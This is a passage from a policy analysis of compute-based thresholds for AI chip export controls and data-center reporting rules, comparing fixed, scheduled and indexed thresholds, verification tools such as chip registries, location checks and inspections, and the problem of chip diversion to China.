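| End of 2024 | 0 | 5 | 100,000 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 21 | 470,000 |
| June 11, 2026 | 25 | 34 | 760,000 |

The FP16 column assumes that every chip runs half as fast in FP16 as in 8-bit formats, as the H100 does.

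Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. An error of that size could put about seven of the 25 sites below the threshold, and five sites outside that count above it. The true totals are probably higher, since the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

A large data center also isn't always one cluster. Its owner may divide it among many customers, and its buildings may not be networked together. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* describes a separate database with a stricter boundary, under which a cluster must be on a continuous campus without significant gaps.

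The number of companies involved has stayed small. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI own 20 of the 25 sites. Oracle, Alibaba, CoreWeave and Fluidstack own one each, and Epoch AI lists no chip owner for the remaining site, in Malaysia. When BIS proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it expected at most 15 companies to report. That estimate fits these figures, and a reporting duty at 10^20 would still be cheap to run. But a ban at the same threshold would force owners to close or break up about two dozen working sites.

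### Fixed, scheduled and indexed thresholds

The argument for keeping a threshold fixed is that a cluster's danger may not depend on how it ranks against others. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s needs about a month to perform 10^26 operations whether it is the largest in the world or the thirtieth largest. If better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, the threshold should fall.

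The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it soon covers ordinary business. Ansari raises this objection to the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months. The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

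With a scheduled threshold, the regulator announces increases in advance so companies can plan around them. The diffusion rule did this for national validated end users, whose allowance was to grow eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. That was a fairly good forecast, since the largest site would grow elevenfold in two years at a rate of 3.3 times a year.

A schedule for raising the threshold could easily have been a bad one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019, and a schedule based on that rate would have allowed for only a sixfold increase over two years. Even the current rate is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or 5 to 26 times over two years. Growth can also stall while a scheduled threshold keeps rising.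 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

A threshold in megawatts would need smaller steps. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

An indexed threshold moves with something the regulator can observe. For example, the January 2026 rule on sales to China caps them at half of what American customers have received. The diffusion rule also indexed its controls on model training. According to Patel and colleagues, that threshold started at 10^26 operations and would have risen with the largest model whose weights were openly available.

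Suppose a reporting rule covered every site with at least half the capacity of the largest site at the time. At the end of 2024, it would have applied to the five sites with 50,000 or more H100-equivalents. In late November 2026, the threshold would have been about 740,000 and at least five sites would again have been above it, so the regulator's workload would hardly have changed. But a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would not have had to report, although it would have had seven times the capacity of the largest site of September 2024.

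Someone also has to measure the index, and the measurements change. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Amazon's New Carlisle site first in early November, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 passed it before the end of the month, at 1,246. On October 30, Epoch AI also cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. A law would have to use the owners' declared figures instead of Epoch AI's, and then one company's decision to build could release its competitors from their duties.

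An index suits export controls meant to preserve a lead, because a lead is relative. For the reason just given, it is poorly suited to a treaty against dangerous systems. A schedule is most useful for allowances that companies must plan their investments around, provided the regulator can correct it.

### What each tool can show

Someone has to confirm the number of chips, whichever chips a rule counts. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related tools by how close they are to use. The table follows those ratings for maturity and adds what each tool requires of owners and customers.

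| Tool | What it can show | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | What an owner is prepared to state | Usable now | Low |
| Exporter records | Which chips a seller sent, and to whom | Usable now | Low |
| Cloud records | How much one provider's customers use | Usable now | Moderate, and high if providers pool data |
| Chip registry | Who should be holding each chip | Near-term | Moderate |
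| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Moderate |
| Inspection | Which chips are present and how they connect | Usable now | High |
| Counters on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | High |

Self-reports and exporter records are most useful together. An owner who wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to leave chips out of its report, but the manufacturer has already recorded the sale. Customs data can add a third record, and Ansari describes research that used it to identify intermediary countries in the chip trade. These records stop at the first buyer, so a buyer who quietly resells chips is still listed as the holder.

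Cloud records can show use as well as possession, but only within one company. The Institute for Security and Technology asked a working group about customers who spread their work over many small rentals. Several members thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size that worried the regulator.

That would lower the rental rule's threshold from 12 million TPP to 1.2 million, or about 76 H100s. Nine Rubin chips would exceed it. Providers would also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of work across accounts to find customers acting together. The working group pointed out that most of the people scrutinized would be lawful users such as researchers and startups. Some members thought a threshold aimed at frontier training could still avoid affecting routine users, since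 they need far less computing.

A registry would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. It should start while few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacked memory used with them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking at these points would be enough to control new chips. It would do much less to control chips already sold, and a registry entry doesn't prove that a chip is still at its recorded location.

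Location checks could test those entries. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen trusted servers to time the chips' replies could cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia already has software that reports which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on the Blackwell generation, and later models may or may not support it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's working group estimated that early versions would locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. Hanoi is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border, so a chip there could appear to be on either side. The group still thought rough signals were worthwhile because officials could use them to decide which chips to ask about first. Location signals can't help with the rental rule, since a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is in a permitted location.

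Only an on-site inspector can see both how many chips are running and how they are connected. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to periodic visits, but they are labor-intensive and show the site only on the day of the visit. A more ambitious standard would add short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the researchers who described it considered it not yet feasible.

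Inspectors also need to find the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centers in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and an installation with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

Counters on the chip would measure total computation, which matters more for a training threshold than for a limit on capacity. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its maker designed them for debugging, and software can access them. An owner with physical control of the chip might therefore falsify the readings. One proposed replacement would take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but nobody has built a working prototype.

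### Diversion and BIS's workload

There is better evidence on how chips are diverted than on how many are. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that traders had re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries where buyers needed no license, and that a meaningful number of H100s were available from Chinese clouds and marketplaces, but they gave no total. They expected smugglers to keep using small orders under the diffusion rule, and cited the network of shell companies through which Huawei had obtained chips and chipmaking tools.

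Renting offers a similar route. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that customers linked to China had hidden their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules. Neither account shows how common this is.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead estimate that nobody can account for around a million chips, after allowing for owners that researchers could probably still identify. This is a very loose upper limit on the number that could be hidden, because many of those chips presumably belong to small companies that have never had a reason to announce them.

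The height of a threshold largely determines how many sites BIS has to consider. A few dozen known sites exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. The rental rule's 12 million TPP corresponds to about one megawatt of H100s, and far more data centers are that large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt, so the number above one megawatt lies between those estimates. Most of them may have no controlled chips or no Chinese customers, but BIS can't tell which ones without information from sellers, operators or informants.

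The diffusion rule would have created a different burden, because companies that wanted validated status had to meet 19 requirements and four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) had to approve each application.

Under the January rule on sales to China, BIS has to check chips in the place where checking is hardest. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that American officials can reliably verify what happens to chips once they are in China, where a buyer can redirect them or hide behind a shell company. In its memo, the institute asks whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to supply the evidence needed for enforcement.

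### Where each kind of limit works better

A per-device limit is easier to enforce when a chip changes hands or crosses a border. A laboratory can test a sample, and a customs officer who opens a crate can compare the label with a list. Few companies make advanced chips, so BIS can concentrate on a few sellers. A buyer can still lie about where the chips are going, but that weakens an aggregate cap at least as much, because the cap relies on the same sales records.

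A limit on single chips fails when the concern is quantity. Patel and colleagues counted more than a million chips that manufacturers had designed for China and shipped there legally. If they were all H20s, their combined FP16 speed would be about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Together at one site, they would exceed the 2023 order's reporting threshold. By Epoch AI's revised figures, H20s supply nearly a quarter of the computing capacity at Huawei's site in Wuhu. A lower chip limit would have blocked the H20s, but it would also have covered weaker chips that do little harm in small numbers.

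A limit on single chips doesn't by itself cover rented chips or domestic clusters. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, so its owner needed no export license to fill it. To learn about such a site, or to slow down what its owner could train there, a government would have to count the chips together. To get the same result with a per-device limit, it would have to restrict the chip itself, even for a university buying one server.
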